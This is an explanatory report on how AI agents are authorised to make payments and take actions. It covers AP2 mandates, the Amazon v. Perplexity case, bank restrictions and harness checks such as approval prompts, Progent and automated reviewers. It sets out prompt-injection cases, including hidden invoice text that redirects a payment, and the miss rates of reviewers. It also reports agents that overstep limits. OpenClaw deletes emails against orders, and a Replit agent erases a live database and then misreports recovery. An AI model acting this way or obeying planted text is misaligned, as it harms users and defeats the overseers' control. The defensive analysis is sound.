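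AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment, such as the user's digital wallet and the merchant's payment processor. Each can be "closed", meaning it applies to one finished purchase, or "open", meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

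| Record | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout, with the goods and price | Merchant signs | Merchant signs |
| Open mandates, with the limits | Not needed | User signs before leaving |
| Closed mandates, for the actual purchase | User signs | Agent signs |
| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor sign | Merchant and payment processor sign |

If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs the resulting checkout. The agent then drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must work without a language model. The user reads the details, confirms them with a fingerprint or similar check, and signs. Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short code computed from its contents, so nobody can attach the approval to a different basket.

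If the user will be absent, the trusted surface shows limits instead of a finished basket. The signed open mandates contain these limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it uses the matching private key to sign closed mandates, which the merchant and payment companies check against the user's limits. In the example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an open mandate permits up to $200 at one shop and expires after an hour. The agent signs a $199 closed mandate thirteen seconds after the open one is issued.

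The signature that records a user's consent may come from the agent's provider instead of the user. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant and payment companies can either rely on a credential issued to the user, perhaps by a bank, or trust the provider directly. If they trust the provider, it obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but if the user later denies having agreed, the main evidence of consent comes from a company with a stake in the dispute.

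AP2 is a published protocol but not yet a formal standard. Its standardisation has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on replacing passwords. An unofficial site, agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, reports that Mastercard and Visa chair FIDO's payments group and that FIDO is also building on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework. OpenAI and Stripe have a separate Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT. Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* reports that OpenAI narrowed its scope in March 2026 to focus on product discovery, which gave merchants more room to run their own checkouts.

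### What the signatures prove in a dispute

Suppose a user lets an agent buy any cordless drill for less than £100 and later disputes a charge of £95. An investigator can collect the mandates and receipts, check the signatures, recompute the fingerprint of the checkout and confirm that all the documents refer to the same purchase. If everything matches, the records count under AP2 as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". The merchant can show that the agent had permission to buy a drill at that price and that nobody altered the order afterwards.

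The mandates do not include the web pages that the agent read. If a planted review led it to choose a poor drill, the signatures would still be valid and the price within the limit. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) demonstrates a similar weakness in AP2. In one of its attacks, called Branded Whisper, planted content changes how the agent ranks products.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The mandates are meant to cap the loss, which in this example is at most £100. How well they protect the user depends on how tightly the user sets the limits.

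Luitel's main criticism is that AP2 documents a purchase but "does not decide who bears the loss". He adds that it does not specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. The protocol explicitly places dispute resolution, retention and retrieval outside its scope. It is meant to supply evidence that card networks and others can use when they set rules on liability.

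That seems a reasonable limit for a technical protocol, which cannot change a customer's legal rights. A user with a perfect record of an unwanted purchase may still be disappointed to get no refund. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says a threshold question in a dispute is whether the agent acted within the authority the consumer gave it. A mandate helps answer that question, but what legally counts as consent to a payment is a separate matter.

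Luitel proposes attaching the same task reference, a random identifier for one job, to the records of every company involved. The agent's provider would turn the user's request into a signed rule, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the shop would check the rule before completing a sale. Investigators could then trace a charge back to the user's original words.

AP2 might have prevented the unwanted shirt purchase. A merchant that follows the protocol must receive a checkout mandate before it completes a sale, and a user who asked only for a search would have had no reason to sign one. But if the shop also accepts ordinary OAuth tokens or a logged-in browser session, the agent could still buy the shirt without a mandate.

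### Which terms would have stopped the fraudulent invoice

Suppose the fraudulent invoice is for £640, bears the name of Hill Plumbing, a real supplier, and contains hidden text with a new account number. The owner's standing rule for invoices below £1,000 could become an open payment mandate with these fields:

```
type:                mandate.payment.open.1
amount range:        GBP, 0 to 100000 (in pence)
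recurrence:          on demand, at most 10 payments
budget:              GBP 3,000 in total
checkout reference:  fingerprint of the linked checkout mandate
agent key:           public key of the invoice agent
expires:             31 December 2026
```

The fraudulent payment fits every limit on the amount. The budget would cap the total if the fraudster tried again, but would not stop the first transfer. (Developers would also need to be careful with units. AP2 defines the amount range in pence or cents, yet one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50, so a careless developer might write a £1,000 limit as 1000, which means £10.)

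The owner could add a list of allowed payees. In AP2, a payee entry has an identifier, a name and an optional website, but no field for a bank account number. If the bank takes the account number from the agent, a manipulated agent could enter Hill Plumbing as the payee, pass the check and still give the bank the fraudster's account number. If the bank instead looks up the account registered under the plumber's identifier, the money goes to the plumber.

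| Term the owner might set | Would it exclude the £640 payment? |
|---|---|
| Permission to make payments | No |
| At most £1,000 | No |
| Exactly £580, the price the plumber quoted | Yes, unless the fraudster learns the price and copies it |
| Payee's name is Hill Plumbing | No, because the invoice uses that name |
| Payee's identifier, with the account looked up by the bank | Yes |
| Account number saved before the invoice arrived | Yes |

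AP2 also doesn't suit this kind of bill well, because it relies on a merchant signing a checkout, and a plumber usually just emails an invoice. A signed invoice would make the fraud harder, provided somebody checked that the signature was the plumber's. The protocol's documentation describes card payments as the starting point and lists bank transfers among its future plans, although the specification already allows methods that send money directly to the merchant.

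Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2, such as a list of allowed account numbers. A bank that did not recognise the new limit would have to treat the check as failed, so the payment would not go through. The rich authorization request described earlier already has a field for the account number.

Allowing payments only to saved account numbers would sometimes block genuine ones, because suppliers change banks and businesses take on new suppliers. The owner would need a way to update the list, ideally after calling the plumber on a known number. If the agent can update the list from an email, hidden text could make it replace the account number and then request the payment.

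## Whether a user can grant access that the bank or website refuses

A bank may refuse to deal with a business owner's AI agent even if the owner has set careful limits on it. The account belongs to the owner, but it runs on the bank's computers and under the bank's terms. The same is true of accounts at online shops. If the customer allows an agent and the company forbids it, it is not obvious whose decision counts. US courts have been considering this question since November 2025 in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. In October 2026, several large US banks announced that they would block outside agents from moving customers' money.

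### How Amazon v. Perplexity began

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, describes how the Assistant shops on Amazon. When a user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then requests the next page from Amazon.

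Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give Comet's assistant its own user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a program to a website, so Amazon could not easily recognise and block it. Amazon tried other technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, then sued when those failed.

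Amazon's case against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and on a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, or went beyond the access it was allowed, and that it obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damages by doing so.

Perplexity replied that its users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. Perplexity argued that if the Assistant opened a page that required a login, the intent to do so belonged to the user who had given the instruction.

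### The tests the two courts applied

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a case is decided. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably win. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she considered Comet's access unauthorised even though users had permitted it.

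Her reasoning came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power Ventures, a rival social media service, accessed Facebook accounts with their owners' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed authorisation both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. Applied to Comet, this rule means that the customer's consent is required but is not enough on its own.

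The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect. At a hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Before considering whether Perplexity had permission, the judges asked who had accessed Amazon's computers at all:

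1. To access a computer, in this law, is to enter the system or some part of it.
2. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers never do so directly.
3. The Assistant cannot be the one that accesses them, because the law applies to "whoever" does so, which means a person or an organisation and not a tool.
4. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's servers.
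5. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The judges also resolved doubts about the law's meaning in Perplexity's favour, as courts do when a statute carries criminal penalties. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

Since Amazon would probably fail to prove access, the court did not need to decide whether Perplexity also needed Amazon's permission. *Power Ventures* remains good law, and the court did not hold that a customer can overrule a website. The judges also left open the case of an agent that runs on its provider's servers, as some now do, and might contact Amazon directly. A purchase that would be lawful when the agent runs on the user's laptop could therefore be legally doubtful when it runs on those servers.

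Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, objects that where the software is located is a poor basis for the rule. He would ask "whose errand" the agent was running. A provider whose agent follows the user's directions would normally inherit the user's right of access, but would lose it by using the session for its own purposes, such as a commercial project the user never asked for. This test seems closer to what people care about, but it fits prompt injection awkwardly, because a manipulated agent serves neither the user nor the provider, and the website may be unable to tell whose errand it is on.

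### Amazon turns to its terms of service

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its user terms of service. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be the one breaking its rules. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* commentary argues that the ruling shifts liability rather than removing it, and that a company could now send legal demands to its own customers. Wu notes that Amazon's terms already let it close the accounts of people who use forbidden agents, but that nothing in the case record suggests it has closed the account of anyone using the Assistant.

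Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court refused on 10 September, so the August opinion stood. In that opinion, the court had warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. The August ruling applied only to the facts then before the court, so new evidence about how Comet works could still change the result. The new complaint also relies more on contract law than on hacking law. No court has yet finally decided whether Amazon's refusal binds Perplexity.

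Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Amazon told shoppers that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. It also complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity made a comparison with Safari instead. A browser is just the customer's way of reaching a shop, so the shop has no such decision to make. Neither analogy fits an agent very well, because an agent does more than a browser, and Comet, unlike a delivery app, works inside the customer's own account.

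### The October 2026 bank restrictions

Three of the largest US banks announced or confirmed limits on outside agents within about a week of each other. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) summarises what each bank said.

| Bank | What it restricts | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not access client accounts | "Rogue agents", which could number in the thousands |
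| Citi | Third-party agents may not log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms | Protection of accounts and customer information |
| Bank of America | Agents have limited access to consumer deposits | Unsettled liability for payments authorised by AI, and customers who cannot trace money an agent has moved |

Agents can still read some account data. Citi lets customers give limited read-only access to certain open banking providers, which are companies that connect apps to bank accounts. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) says the banks generally still allow authorised connectors to read balances. An agent that summarises a month's spending can therefore keep working, while the invoice agent could find the plumber's bill but not pay it.

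Two of the banks described their restrictions as temporary. JPMorgan will block outside agents until it finishes its own tools for protecting customers. Bank of America is working with agent providers to decide who should be liable, and thinks a person should approve money leaving an account. The broker Charles Schwab, which was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, took a similar position in the same week.

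The banks also have money at stake. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that agents could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. A customer with $10,000 would earn $10 a year at that rate and $400 at 4%. Many people never move their money, but an agent could do it for them every night.

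JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half of what they earn, according to the Apollo report. The economist thinks losing cheap deposits could affect lending as well as profits. Banks have raised the movement of deposits with regulators, who have privately welcomed the restrictions.

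This motive does not make the security reasons false. Transfers between accounts in the same customer's name could help distinguish the two. If the receiving bank has checked the name, a fraudster gains little from such a transfer, but the first bank still loses the deposit. A bank concerned mainly about fraud could therefore allow these transfers early on. The reported restrictions contain no such exception. JPMorgan is also building its own tool for moving idle cash, called Smart Cash.

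### What open banking law gives a customer's representative

US law gives customers a stronger claim to their data than to the use of an agent for payments. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires banks to make account information available to consumers electronically. The Act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress wrote this definition long before people had AI assistants, and it is uncertain whether it covers the companies that provide them.

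The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau completed a rule in October 2024 that would have required banks to share a customer's data with third parties the customer had authorised. Third parties would have had to renew that authorisation every year. Banks challenged the rule in court. In August 2025 the Bureau reopened it and asked who should count as a representative, including whether the word covers only someone with a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. A federal court in Kentucky then barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule while it reconsidered. At the end of 2025, the statute gave customers a right to their data, but there was no enforceable rule on who could collect it for them.

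Even the 2024 rule covered only information, including the account details needed to start a payment. It would not have required a bank to let an agent log in and make the payment. According to Albu, officials still thought in October 2026 that the law might need clarification on how customers authorise autonomous systems to make transactions.

Britain and the European Union have gone further since 2018 by requiring banks to accept payment requests from licensed companies acting with the customer's explicit consent. Banks can still refuse access if they have good evidence of fraud. An AI provider would need a licence, or a partner that has one, to make these requests.

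### The case for letting services refuse

The argument for a bank's right to refuse has roughly these steps:

1. The bank cannot tell from a valid request whether the user wanted it or hidden text caused it.
2. The bank has to investigate disputed payments and may have to refund some of them.
3. A company that runs a system and carries part of its risk may decide which software can use it.
4. The bank may therefore refuse agents until it can tell wanted actions from manipulated ones.

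Brave's 2025 attack on Comet shows that the danger of manipulation is real. It took place inside accounts where the user had already logged in, which is also how the Assistant shops. Banks have trouble even telling an agent from a person, and one agent telephoned a bank directly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, which relays a report by Axios.

But the bank lacks information partly because of how these systems are designed. Tokens can already identify the agent as well as the user, and a signed mandate can set a payee and a limit. A bank that accepted these could refuse an unfamiliar payee and still let the agent pay the electricity bill. It would still miss some manipulated requests, so its lack of information is a better reason to limit payments tightly than to refuse them all. Agent makers share the blame when they decline to identify their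 software, as Perplexity did.

The most disputed step is whether running the system gives a company the final say over access. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that companies need the power to refuse access so they can fend off hostile attacks, but he expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

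### The case for the user's choice

Users and agent makers start from the customer's rights:

1. A customer may shop and make payments in their own account.
2. People may ordinarily use a tool or a helper for things they are entitled to do themselves.
3. An agent that follows the customer's instructions is such a tool or helper.
4. A company that accepts the customer but refuses the agent is therefore restricting the customer's choice of tool.
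5. It should not be free to do so merely because the agent threatens its business.

This argument is persuasive in large part because of competition. An agent can buy an item without viewing the advertising around it, and Perplexity accuses Amazon of wanting to protect that advertising. Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. If any company could keep out rival agents just by objecting, the largest companies could allow only their own agents on their sites.

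The comparison with human helpers only partly supports agent makers. Banks let people act for a customer, but often on conditions, such as a registered power of attorney or a separate login for a company's bookkeeper. The customer's right to choose a helper also doesn't cover what an agent does when manipulated, because it is then not following the customer's instructions. That right is a good reason for banks to offer agents some form of access, but not for them to accept any agent on the same terms as the customer.

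### What happens if users share their passwords

A refusal protects customers only if it keeps the agent out. A customer who cannot connect an agent officially may give it their banking password instead, which brings back the problems that OAuth solved. The bank also loses the limits that a mandate would have set, and its records may no longer show that an agent was involved.

Tom's Hardware reports that banks have already detected AI agents in customers' accounts, and that some of the agents tried to make transactions. Sharing a login often breaks the bank's rules, and some bank terms from November 2026 make the customer bear losses. A customer who has shared a password might therefore hesitate to report a suspicious payment, which would give a fraudster more time.

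There seems to be no public evidence on whether the October restrictions have led more people to share passwords. Some customers will probably pay their bills themselves instead, and Schwab's figures show that a company can detect at least some agents when they try to log in. Read-only connections also remove one reason to share a password, since an agent that only needs balances can get them officially. For payments, a bank could offer a separate agent login with a low spending limit and a fixed list of payees. The customer could cancel that login without changing their own password.

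## How systems check each action before it runs

The harness can hold an agent's tool call until a person or another program decides whether to send it to the bank or mail service. When the agent tries to pay an invoice, the harness, unlike the bank, can check the payment against both the invoice and the owner's request.

Michael and Roesner compare such checks by how a user specifies a rule, how the system turns the rule into an internal policy, and how it enforces that policy. Suppose a user writes "pay our usual suppliers, up to £1,000". A language model might turn this into a list of account numbers and a limit, and ordinary code might then check every payment against them. The check fails if the user leaves out a condition, if the model lists the wrong accounts, or if some payments bypass the code.

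### Research designs and commercial agents

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 that let users set their own permissions. Twelve keep the user's effort low, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the user's request. Eleven express rules formally, in logic or a specialised programming language. Twelve enforce rules deterministically, so that the same action under the same policy always gets the same answer. (They include designs that ask the user and mechanically apply the answer, although people do not always answer alike.)

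None of the 21 proposals fully combines low effort, deterministic enforcement and formally expressed rules. Of the twelve low-effort designs, five enforce their rules deterministically and two others express them formally. This is probably largely because plain language is easy to write but hard to turn into exact rules. None of the 21 comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

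In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents. Two of them, Claude and ChatGPT, are chatbots that can connect to services such as Gmail. Claude Cowork and Codex work on the user's computer, and ChatGPT's agent mode operates a remote browser.

| Agent | How it handled actions | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Stop it from sometimes approving actions itself under "Needs approval" |
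| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to a folder or permission to delete files | Withdraw that permission from an old session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that needed permission | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Acted in the remote browser without asking | Set any permissions |
| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional automated reviewer | Use the reviewer for some tools and not others |

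With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked first. Anthropic has since changed how most Claude apps handle approvals.

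### Approval prompts

With an approval prompt, the harness pauses after the model outputs a tool call and shows the user the proposed action. If the user allows it, the harness runs the call. If not, the model receives a refusal and can try something else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found such prompts in 15 production systems.

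In some of these systems, the user approves the tool rather than the particular command. The prompt "Allow the agent to use payments?" would be nearly useless to the owner of the small business. A better prompt would show the payee, the amount of £640 and the full account number. Even that would stop the fraud only if the owner checked the account number against a source other than the invoice, but users approve most of the prompts they see.

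Approving actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose a user tells an agent never to send salary figures to the firm's outside accountant. The agent copies the figures into a quarterly summary, saves the file under an ordinary name and asks to email it to the accountant, who is an approved recipient. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which every step passes its own check.

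Showing the user a complete log would supply the missing evidence, but the user would have to work out which earlier steps matter. The paper proposes a prompt that compares the combined effect of the steps with the user's original rule. It acknowledges that such a summary has its own risks. One is presumably that users will trust it when it is wrong.

The user makes the final decision at a permission prompt, but the provider chooses which actions trigger a prompt and what information it shows. ChatGPT's agent mode did not give users this decision.

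### Binding an approval to one action

An approval protects the user only if the action that runs is the one the user approved. Permission to "pay the plumber" doesn't specify the amount or account number, so the agent could fill them in afterwards from a fraudulent invoice.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture, shows how a developer can prevent this:

1. The software prepares the exact request, with every value filled in.
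2. It computes a digest, or hash, of the request, much as AP2 does for a shop's checkout.
3. The user approves that digest, and the software records who approved it, an expiry time (15 minutes in the lecture's example) and a number that works only once.
4. Just before the action, the software recomputes the digest and checks that the facts behind the approval still hold.
5. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request for approval.

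*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval failures in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12 cases, the user's approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as someone rewriting a script after it was approved but before it ran.

A digest of the request alone would not catch every such change. Suppose the owner approves a £640 payment to "Hill Plumbing, account on file". Before the payment runs, hidden text in another email leads the agent to change the account on file. The request's wording and digest stay the same, but the money now goes to the fraudster. The software would also have to check that the supplier record had not changed.

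Santos-Grueiro's proposed check requires a current approval for the exact action and evidence that the relevant facts are the same as when the user approved it. All the evidence must belong to the same approval. Otherwise, a program could combine an old approval that nobody had withdrawn with up-to-date facts from a newer, withdrawn approval, and carry out an action that no valid approval covers.

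Agents did not reliably make this check themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the authorisation rule, then changed the relevant facts while the models were working. When they weren't told about the change, all five usually finished the tasks anyway, even when they could have looked it up.

In a set of coding tasks, three models submitted 12 releases after approval had been withdrawn. A service that checked only whether the code was unchanged accepted all 12, while one that also checked whether the approval was still in effect accepted none. In a separate timing test, such checks added less than a millisecond on average, so speed is not a good reason to omit them.

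Binding an approval to a specific action does not protect an owner who approves the wrong action. If the prompt shows the fraudster's account number and the owner clicks "allow", the digest will match and the check will pass.

### Why "confirm before acting" is not an enforced limit

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who was running it on a Mac mini in her home. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

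The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. When Yue connected her main inbox, it began deleting messages. According to Krebs on Security, her screenshots showed it ignoring her instant messages ordering it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue believes the size of the inbox triggered compaction. Compaction shortens a long conversation, usually by replacing its older parts with a summary, so that the model has room to continue. If the summary omits an instruction to wait, the model no longer receives that instruction. Yue's explanation fits the agent's good behaviour on the smaller inbox.

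No attacker was involved, so this was overreach and not prompt injection. The instruction was text in the model's context, and the model could lose it, misread it or give it too little weight. The agent still had a credential that let it delete mail. If Yue had withheld permission to delete, or if the harness had paused every deletion until she clicked a button, she would not have lost any messages when the model forgot the instruction.

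UT Austin's lecture describes a similar case from July 2025, involving the coding service Replit. A user had repeatedly told an agent not to change any code, but it ran a destructive command on the live database, erasing records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A single credential had given it access to both the test system and the live one.

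The same weakness matters more when there is an attacker. If the owner of the small business types "always ask me before paying", an attacker can hide text in the invoice claiming that the owner has already agreed, and the model may accept the claim. A confirmation step in the harness runs whether or not the model accepts it, provided the agent cannot turn the step off.

### Standing rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that places standing rules between an agent and its tools. Simplified rules for the invoice agent might look like this:

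```
allow   search_mail
allow   make_payment   when amount <= 1000 and account in saved_accounts
forbid  edit_saved_accounts
```

Progent checks every tool call against the "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules. It blocks any call that matches neither. The fraudulent payment fails because its account number is not on the saved list.

Few owners would write such rules themselves, so Progent can have a language model write them from the user's request. The model can also propose changes as the agent learns more, which creates an opening for hidden text. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, to compare the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

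*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The new rules cannot allow anything the old ones blocked unless a person approves the change. That person can decide case by case or choose in advance to accept or refuse all such changes.

The outcome for the invoice depends on the initial rules. If they allow no payments, allowing one to the fraudster's account widens the policy, and the owner can refuse the change. But if they already allow payments below £1,000 to any account, the model might read the fraudulent invoice and restrict payments to the account number it found there. That policy is narrower, so Progent would apply it automatically. The payment to the fraudster would go through, and the rules would block payments to the real plumber. The solver compares how much each policy allows and cannot check whether the account number is genuine.

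Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted attacks. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though they had set it to accept every policy that widened the assistant's permissions. On another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When people reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so a careful user would face few requests.

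This version of Progent, revised since Michael and Roesner's survey, comes close to combining low effort, formal rules and deterministic enforcement. But if a rule is wrong, the system will still enforce it every time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier version, whose guarantees depended on correct and complete rules. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users can still undermine the system by describing a task vaguely or mistakenly approving a wider policy.

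Progent can also apply permanent rules from several parties in order of priority. An accountancy firm could forbid payments to new accounts, and neither its clients nor the model that writes the rules for each task could override that. So in a firm, the deployer would set the limits that no other rule could loosen. A user who subscribes directly could set these limits personally, but might well leave that to the model.

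### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a model that decides in the user's place whether an action may run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it worked at launch:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits inside the user's project folder.
2. For everything else, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
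3. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning at length.
4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removes tool results because they may contain hidden instructions. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

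Anthropic measured how often the reviewer blocked harmless actions and how often it let harmful ones through.

| Test | Number of actions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by staff's agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as consent to overwrite the project's history.

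BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of an outside test, reports that on deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode missed 81% of 142 actions that went too far. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because another Claude model did much of the labelling and some of the missed actions never reached the reviewer. It still suggests that the reviewer performs worst when the user's wishes are unclear.

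OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its use at the company with an example of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a closed area with limited access, and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of three serious kinds of prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues say people could still mislead it, and they do not expect this kind of system to offer deterministic guarantees.

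A July 2026 test gives some idea of how much a reviewer adds. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without any safeguards, so the models themselves resisted almost all the attacks. OpenAI's reviewer made a bigger difference with GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attacks' success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks were designed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

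A payment is a hard case for this design. The reviewer would receive the owner's request, "find the plumber's invoice and pay it", and a call to pay Hill Plumbing £640 at a certain account number, but not the invoice itself. A payment to the plumber's real account would look the same except for the digits. If the reviewer accepts account numbers the agent found itself, it will probably let the fraud through, but refusing them would also block payments on genuine invoices. The scan of tool results might catch the hidden text first. If it doesn't, the reviewer would need a saved account number to check against.

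OpenAI calls its feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate in that the agent gains no new access, but a model that the provider trained and instructed now decides whether to refuse an action, instead of the user. Anthropic's users can list trusted services and add types of action to block, and a company's administrators can turn auto mode off.

Many people will never change these settings, so the provider in effect sets the limit for them. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, after the mode caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in a test. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

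### Agents that answer permission requests themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a separate reviewer because an agent trained to finish a task may treat a request for permission as an obstacle. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) found evidence of this in phone agents. While an agent was doing a chore on an Android phone, the researchers showed it a pop-up in which an app requested a permission. In one case, the agent only had to set an alarm, but the pop-up requested microphone access so that the user could stop alarms by voice.

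The study covered 67 tasks in five apps. Each task ran once with a permission it needed and three times with permissions it didn't need, for a total of 1,072 trials across four models. The table shows how often each model clicked "Allow", both normally and when instructed to work through whether the task strictly required the permission.

| Model | Needed permission | Unneeded permission | Needed, with extra instructions | Unneeded, with extra instructions |
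|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

The extra instructions almost eliminated unnecessary grants but also made the agents refuse most of the permissions they needed. A shorter reminder worked better for Gemini and Qwen. Unnecessary grants fell to about 20% for both models, which still granted more than 90% of the needed permissions.

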